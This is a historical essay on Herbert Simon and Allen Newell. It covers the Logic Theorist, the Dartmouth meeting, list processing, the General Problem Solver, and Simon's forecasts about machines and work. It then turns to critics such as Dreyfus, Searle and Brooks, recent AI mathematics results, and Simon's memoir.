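In *Problem-Solving*, a review of Simon's memoir, Lewis thinks Simon missed the sardonic touch in both replies. Lewis is probably right, since few authors would cheerfully say they had wasted the ten years they spent on their masterpiece. Russell also conceded less than he seemed to. He granted that machines could do deduction, but Newell and Simon held that discovering a proof is not a deductive process.

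### The Dartmouth meeting

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, wanted to bring together people working on thinking machines. With Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, he asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month study of "artificial intelligence", a name he chose. The foundation gave them $7,500, half of what they wanted.

The meeting ran from about June 18 to August 17, 1956, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which relies largely on participants' notes. It was more like a long, loose seminar than a conference. Ray Solomonoff listed 20 people who came, but only three to eight attended on a typical day, and only he, McCarthy and Minsky stayed for the whole summer.

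McCarthy had visited Newell and Simon at Carnegie Tech and invited them. His list of May 26 lists them for the first two weeks, but nobody seems to have recorded how long they stayed. Trenchard More, who took attendance from July 16 to 27, recorded neither of them, though he later remembered following them up the stairs to afternoon tea.

If Newell and Simon came when McCarthy expected them, they left more than a month before the JOHNNIAC's first proof. They would have had a complete, hand-tested design but no machine results. *Directory of Box A* lists their report on the design among the papers that survive from the meeting. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) remembers them and Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program, as the only people there with results from computer programs. He was writing from memory 31 years later, and the dates make his claim doubtful for the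 Logic Theorist.

The other participants were not especially impressed by the Logic Theorist. Minsky said later that it didn't surprise him because he had sketched a program for geometry and worked through it by hand in about an hour. Simon admitted that he and Newell had probably been fairly arrogant and hadn't wanted to hear from the others either. In his notes, Solomonoff listed learning "how poor most thought in this field is" among the benefits of the summer.

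For some years Newell and Simon kept calling their work "complex information processing", a term that fits people and organizations as well as machines, rather than adopting McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence".

Several programs that could be called artificial intelligence came before the Logic Theorist. Christopher Strachey had written a checkers program in 1951, Samuel's also came earlier, and the pattern recognizer that converted Newell was already running in 1954. In March 2026, Shrager (2026) wrote in *Executable Archaeology* that the Logic Theorist was "widely regarded" as the first artificial intelligence program. By November, in a paper with the same main title, he and Moews had changed this to "regarded by some", which is more accurate. Laird and Rosenbloom make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. They call the Logic Theorist the first program designed to solve problems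 the way people do. It was also an early and influential example of heuristic search, in which a program generates possible steps and uses rules of thumb to choose which ones to try.

### List processing

The three had to invent a way to program the Logic Theorist. Nobody could know beforehand how many subproblems a proof would need or how long each would be, so the programmer couldn't set aside the right amount of memory. They developed list processing, which stores symbols in linked chains that can grow and change while the program runs. Each link holds a symbol and the address of the next link. To insert a new link, the program changes one address in the existing chain and leaves everything else where it is.

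Newell, Shaw and Simon built this into a series of Information Processing Languages, or IPLs. McCarthy used the IPLs' idea of list processing in Lisp, which he began in 1958. Lisp automatically recovered unused memory, which IPL programmers had to track themselves. It soon became the standard language for artificial intelligence, and by the early 1970s hardly anyone used IPL.

### Thinking aloud and the General Problem Solver

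Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) proposed that a program could serve as a theory of how someone thinks. Such a program predicts which problems the person will solve and how difficult each will be, so an experiment can show that it is wrong. SSRC's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* describes a three-week institute that summer where psychologists could learn the method. Participants spent part of it studying existing programs, including one that proved theorems in logic, and most came a week early to learn basic programming.

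The Carnegie group gathered evidence by asking people to think aloud while they solved problems. Psychologists had discredited introspection decades earlier, so the group had to show that its method was different. It asked subjects only to say what they were thinking as they went along, not to explain how their minds worked.

The transcripts showed that people pursued goals more directly than the Logic Theorist did. In the summer of 1957, Newell and Simon studied one subject's transcript and found what they called means-ends analysis, in which a person compares the present state with the goal and then picks an action known to reduce the difference. They and Shaw made this the core of a new program, the General Problem Solver. For each kind of problem, a programmer described the possible situations and actions and which actions reduced which differences, while the problem-solving part of the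 program stayed the same.

Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate the method with a traveler in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The largest difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and flying reduces it. But the traveler can't board a plane yet, because he is not at the airport and has no ticket. Each obstacle becomes a subgoal, and the program applies the same method to it. The airport is only a few miles away, so he can take a cab.

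The program could also get lost in its subgoals. Simon described it as tending to burrow into "a deep pit of successive subgoals", with no way for its top levels to regain control. A traveler working this way might go to the bank for money to buy a ticket, get absorbed in a problem there and miss the plane. Milwaukee's playground managers had similarly lost sight of their larger aim.

In the mid-1960s Newell and Simon began to write programs as collections of if-then rules, called production systems. A rule can apply whenever its condition is met, so a program doesn't have to finish one subgoal before responding to something else. As with the General Problem Solver, a person still had to formulate the problem, and deciding which facts and actions matter is often the hardest part.

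Newell and Simon brought this research together in *Human Problem Solving* (1972), which they had started in the late 1950s. One of its puzzles is the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The rightmost column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column is therefore L + L + 1, which makes R odd. In one recorded stretch, the subject tries 7 for R and infers that L is 3. That fits the column, but so does 8, the correct answer. Newell and Simon charted each step to compare a person's path with a program's. They concluded that the task determines much of what people do, as the maze had done for Simon's hungry animal in 1956.

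It was their last major project together, though they stayed close friends and talked nearly every week until Newell died in 1992.

Simon and Newell also helped make computer science a subject at Carnegie Tech. The school's first computer arrived in about 1956, along with Alan Perlis, who became their main ally. In 1961 four departments started an informal graduate program in computer science, and Newell left RAND to become a professor. A separate department followed in 1965. Newell and Perlis won large grants for it from ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and it quickly became one of the country's leading computer science departments.

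## Forecasts, the Turing Award lecture and the memoir, 1957–1991

On November 14, 1957, Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Some later accounts put it in 1956, but Simon and Newell (1958) give the 1957 date in *Heuristic Problem Solving* and explain that they wrote the address together.

His listeners used mathematics to plan production and schedule work. Simon told them that they had mostly solved well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method. Most of what executives decide isn't like that. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and nobody can put an exact number on how good a school system is. Simon thought that heuristic programs would soon help with these problems too, though he warned that very few such programs existed yet. Conversable Economist, an economics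 blog, reprints long extracts from the address, including four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it.
2. A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative claims about such programs.

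The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue relied on brute-force search, examining about 200 million positions a second. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), Newell and Simon had called this method "a much less promising direction" for chess than it had once seemed.

Computers took longer to find an important theorem. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but few mathematicians outside the specialty had worried about it. The clear successes came in 2026. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems, and in October the company released several hundred more results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress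 in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) put the October total at 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had tried. The release listed 63 percent of these 372 as fully solved, and 42 percent came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

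Then, on November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found "working with Claude", its language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had isolated the statement, confirmed with two separate tools that the code proves exactly that statement, and run the proof through several independent checkers.

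Simon's second forecast has therefore come true, 59 years late. Bernhard Riemann had stated the theorem, but in 1957 Simon used "discover" to mean finding a proof, which is what he said the Logic Theorist did. The machine's share of the credit varies. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt.

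Nobody can say exactly when, or whether, the music forecast came true, because critics have never agreed on a test for "considerable aesthetic value". When he made the forecast, Simon already knew of a computer at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina, and a judge he trusted had found the result interesting. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach.

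The fourth forecast came partly true. In 1975 Newell and Simon said that models based on symbols dominated research on problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory. Those are three areas of one branch of psychology, and Newell and Simon had helped build the models themselves.

### Machines and jobs

Simon made a bolder forecast in *The Shape of Automation* (1965), writing that "within twenty years" machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". The forecast is probably older. The book collected earlier essays, and *This week in The History of AI*, a web series, places the sentence in one first published in 1960, *The New Science of Management Decision*. That would put the end of the twenty years in 1980.

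Machines still can't do all human work, but they have recently come much closer. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The index covers only work that people can deliver over the internet, so it leaves out nurses, plumbers and most of the other workers included in Simon's forecast.

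Simon didn't expect mass unemployment. He called himself a technical radical and an economic conservative. Gray (1970), reviewing the book for a student newspaper, found this "a remarkable juxtaposition". The two positions are consistent because of comparative advantage, the principle that a country that is better at making everything still gains from trade.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or make 10 repairs, while a person can process 5 invoices or make 2 repairs. The machine is faster at both, but a repair takes the machine as long as 10 invoices and takes the person only as long as 2.5. If the person spends an hour on repairs instead of invoices, the machine can make two fewer repairs and use the time to process 20 more invoices. Together they make the same number of repairs and process 15 more invoices. As long as machine time is scarce, the person is worth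 employing.

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Simon used the principle of comparative advantage to predict which jobs people would keep. He thought people would compete with machines longest in jobs that need eyes, hands and legs in untidy surroundings, and he expected more people to work face to face with others. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks these predictions have held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known ones about artificial intelligence. Comparative advantage shows that people will have something useful to do, but not that they will earn enough to live on, especially if machines become cheap and plentiful.

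The economist Robert Heilbroner had the opposite worry. Simon had projected an average family income of $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after the year 2000. Heilbroner's review of the book, quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), extended the projection to $224,000 by about 2066 and suggested that people would run out of things to want long before then. Simon (1966) replied in a letter that he and Heilbroner would have no trouble spending $28,000 a year, and asked whether Heilbroner was really worried about the "common man". He wrote that the world's economic problems were "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance". In Dissent's *The Automation Bogy* he made fun of a future in which people must eat until they vomit but can't buy food because they have no jobs. He was right about scarcity, but the average American family in 2006 had less than half the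 income he had projected, adjusted for inflation.

### The dispute with Dreyfus

Simon's best-known critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for RAND, which he later expanded into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He compared the 1957 forecasts with the results by then and found a pattern of quick success on simple problems followed by a stall. He thought researchers who called the early successes progress toward human intelligence were like a man who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon.

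Dreyfus's deeper argument was about relevance. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before working out any moves, while a program of that time had to count out moves from the start. In everyday life, which facts matter depends on the situation. A programmer can write rules for picking out the relevant facts, but the program then needs more rules for when to apply them. Dreyfus concluded that people don't cope with the world by following rules.

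Simon agreed with part of this. In the 1975 lecture, he and Newell said that grandmasters seldom look at more than a hundred lines of play. They attributed this to memory, since a master recognizes something like 50,000 patterns of pieces, and each suggests what to do. They saw no reason why a program couldn't store the patterns too.

Dreyfus was right about the programs of the 1960s and about the pace of progress. His argument is much weaker against programs that learn patterns from examples, because nobody has to write rules of relevance for them.

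In 1975, Newell and Simon explained the missed dates by saying that few people had worked on chess programs and that money and staff had determined how fast the whole field progressed. This doesn't excuse the missed dates, because forecasting a date also means forecasting how much effort people will make. In 1991, with the chess forecast 24 years overdue, Simon told an interviewer that he still felt good about it and that "only the time frame was a bit short."

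Simon also asked what should happen if machines did catch up. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence and a friend, describes what she called his referendum in *Herbert Simon*, a chapter of *This Could Be Important*. If computers shared human values, were less prone to human frailty and could carry those values on better than people can, should people vote to let the computers replace them? According to her journal for November 3, 1974, she didn't reject the idea out of hand, "which astonished him". Simon had once nearly been thrown out of a dinner party at Yale for asking the same question. McCorduck adds that human values change and that the machines might have values of their own, difficulties she thinks he would have accepted.

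### Symbols and search

Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, in Minneapolis on October 20, 1975. In their lecture they argued that computer science is an empirical science. They did not call it experimental, because some of its ways of observing, like those of astronomy and geology, don't fit the usual picture of an experiment. But they considered each new program an experiment, because its makers have to run it to learn how it behaves. The makers can also inspect the program to see why it failed, so they don't need to test a hundred copies of a theorem prover to find out that its search has become unmanageably large.

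Newell and Simon thought the field had begun to find laws like the germ theory of disease, which is short and has exceptions but helps doctors know what kind of cause to look for. They proposed two such laws for intelligence.

The first is about physical symbol systems. A symbol is a physical pattern, such as a string of bits, and symbols combine into expressions. A physical symbol system is a machine, or a brain, that stores such expressions and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. It also needs two abilities:

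- **Designation.** An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.
- **Interpretation.** The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out.

In the Logic Theorist, for example, an address in a list designates a stored theorem because the program can use the address to fetch the theorem. The program is interpreting when it reads the name of a method and runs that method. Ordinary computers meet the definition, and Newell and Simon believed people do too.

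They then stated their hypothesis, that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people can organize any large enough system of this kind to act with the full range of human intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be such a system. They insisted that evidence could prove the hypothesis wrong. Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of working programs, including the General Problem Solver, and their evidence for necessity was the success of such programs as models of human thinking. They also counted the lack of a serious competitor in their favor, but they considered only behaviorism and Gestalt psychology, and a better competitor might not have matured yet.

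The second law is that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. Stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. Newell and Simon's simplest example is the algebraic equation 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. A program could try one number after another until both sides match. A better program compares the equation with the target form, "X = some number", and removes the differences. It subtracts 2X from both sides, subtracts 3, and divides by 3 to get X = 4. It makes no wrong moves because it uses information about equations to generate each step.

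If each position in a game allows 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 lines. Newell and Simon therefore held that a system shows intelligence by how much search it avoids. As an example, they asked whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. Trying every arrangement would take almost forever. But the missing corners are the same color, and each domino covers one square of each color, so the answer is no. They admitted that nobody knew how a program could find this way of looking at the problem.

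A system can reduce its search only if the problem has some pattern to exploit. When solutions are scattered at random, as food was for the hungry animal Simon described in 1956, one searcher can do better than another only by luck.

### Searle, Brooks and neural networks

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle attacked the idea that manipulating symbols is enough for a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes out answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't either.

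Searle's Chinese room argument does little to weaken the hypothesis as Newell and Simon worded it, because their wording concerns intelligent action, and the argument assumes that the man in the room acts intelligently. But it counts against Simon's 1957 claim that there were already "machines that think". The lecture's definition of designation requires only that a system have access to an object and behave in ways that depend on it. Searle would say that a system can meet both conditions and still mean nothing by its symbols.

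Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, disputed the hypothesis's claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) he argued that robots do better without a central store of symbols describing the world. His robots linked sensors to movements through layers of simple behaviors, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering. One robot, apparently named Herbert after Simon, roamed the laboratory collecting empty soda cans. These robots showed that a machine can do useful things in a messy room without the kind of reasoning Newell and Simon had in mind, but collecting cans is far from the general intelligence their hypothesis describes.

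Neural networks are a harder test. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody writes its rules or decides what its internal patterns stand for. If such a model can find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations, it seems general intelligence may not need a symbol system.

The answer depends on whether one looks at the computer or at the network running on it. The model runs on an ordinary computer, which is a physical symbol system, so its success supports sufficiency, but in a rather trivial way. Newell and Simon said that their hypothesis went beyond the general point that a universal computer can carry out any computation, because it made a claim about how an intelligent system is organized. To test that claim, researchers have to look for symbols inside the network.

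In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues gave models short sequences that follow a rule such as "the third item repeats the first", using items with no meaning of their own. Parts of the early layers turn the items into something like variables, A and B. Parts of the middle layers work out which variable comes next, and parts of the later layers retrieve the item it stands for. That last step looks a lot like designation. On this evidence, people don't have to build symbols into an intelligent machine, but it may still need them. The evidence is limited to one family of simple rules, though, and the network's variables may lack other properties the lecture required, such as staying unchanged until something deliberately alters them.

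Heuristic search has held up better. When a language model proposes a proof and Lean checks it, they act as the generator and the test that the lecture described. The model is a neural network that has learned which steps look promising, and Lean is a program that manipulates symbols by strict rules.

### *Models of My Life*

Simon published his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, in 1991. Gladwin's review, also titled *Models of My Life*, describes the book's four parts, which Simon called a "four-panel triptych". They cover his life up to twenty-one, his years as a young scientist, the "View from the Mountain" and his research after sixty. Simon also sorts his life into four themes: scientist and teacher, private person, university politician and science politician.

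Simon's main metaphor for his life in the memoir is a maze. He had used a maze in his 1956 paper on choice, and the same ideas led him to write his only short story, "The Apple", about a man in a castle who can walk from room to room but never go back. He says in the memoir that he made very few deliberate, wrenching decisions and mostly responded in the obvious way to whatever opportunity came up. Some of the record supports this, including the fact that he became a political scientist to avoid an accounting course.

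But he gave one of the four themes, probably deliberately, to the politician who worked to "build and shape the environment" for his research. McCorduck also quotes the memoir's explanation of why he never moved to Harvard, Stanford or MIT. He wanted to win without the advantage of a famous university, so that nobody could doubt he had won fairly. This seems to have been a deliberate choice, and he kept to it for half a century.

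Gladwin enjoyed the book so much that he boarded the wrong train while reading it, and he was struck by how much of Simon's story is also the history of artificial intelligence. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, was more critical in *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991). She thought Simon barely acknowledged four decades of argument over artificial intelligence and dismissed most of it as romantic resistance. Simon compared himself to Darwin and Galileo, whose opponents also disliked what science showed about their place in the world. Turkle found the same habit in his account of his private life, where he looks for rules in painful episodes and then closes the subject. Simon had called his life a "maze without a Minotaur", and she suspected that he hadn't looked for one. In the interview that accompanied her review, he conceded that any model built around decisions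 "gives us an overrational idea of humans".

Her complaint about the missing controversies is fair. Dreyfus had raised a real difficulty about relevance, and comparing critics to the opponents of Galileo doesn't answer it.

The historian Hunter Crowther-Heyck supplied much of the background missing from Simon's memoir in *Herbert A. Simon: The Bounds of Reason in Modern America* (2005). Simon tells his story mainly through ideas and chance opportunities. Crowther-Heyck adds the foundations and military agencies that paid for American behavioral science after the war, and shows how actively Simon cultivated them. He also sees more of a plan in Simon's career than Simon admitted. He distinguishes sciences of choice, such as economics, which start from individuals deciding freely, from sciences of control, which study how groups and surroundings shape what people do. He thinks Simon kept changing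 fields because he spent his life trying to join the two.
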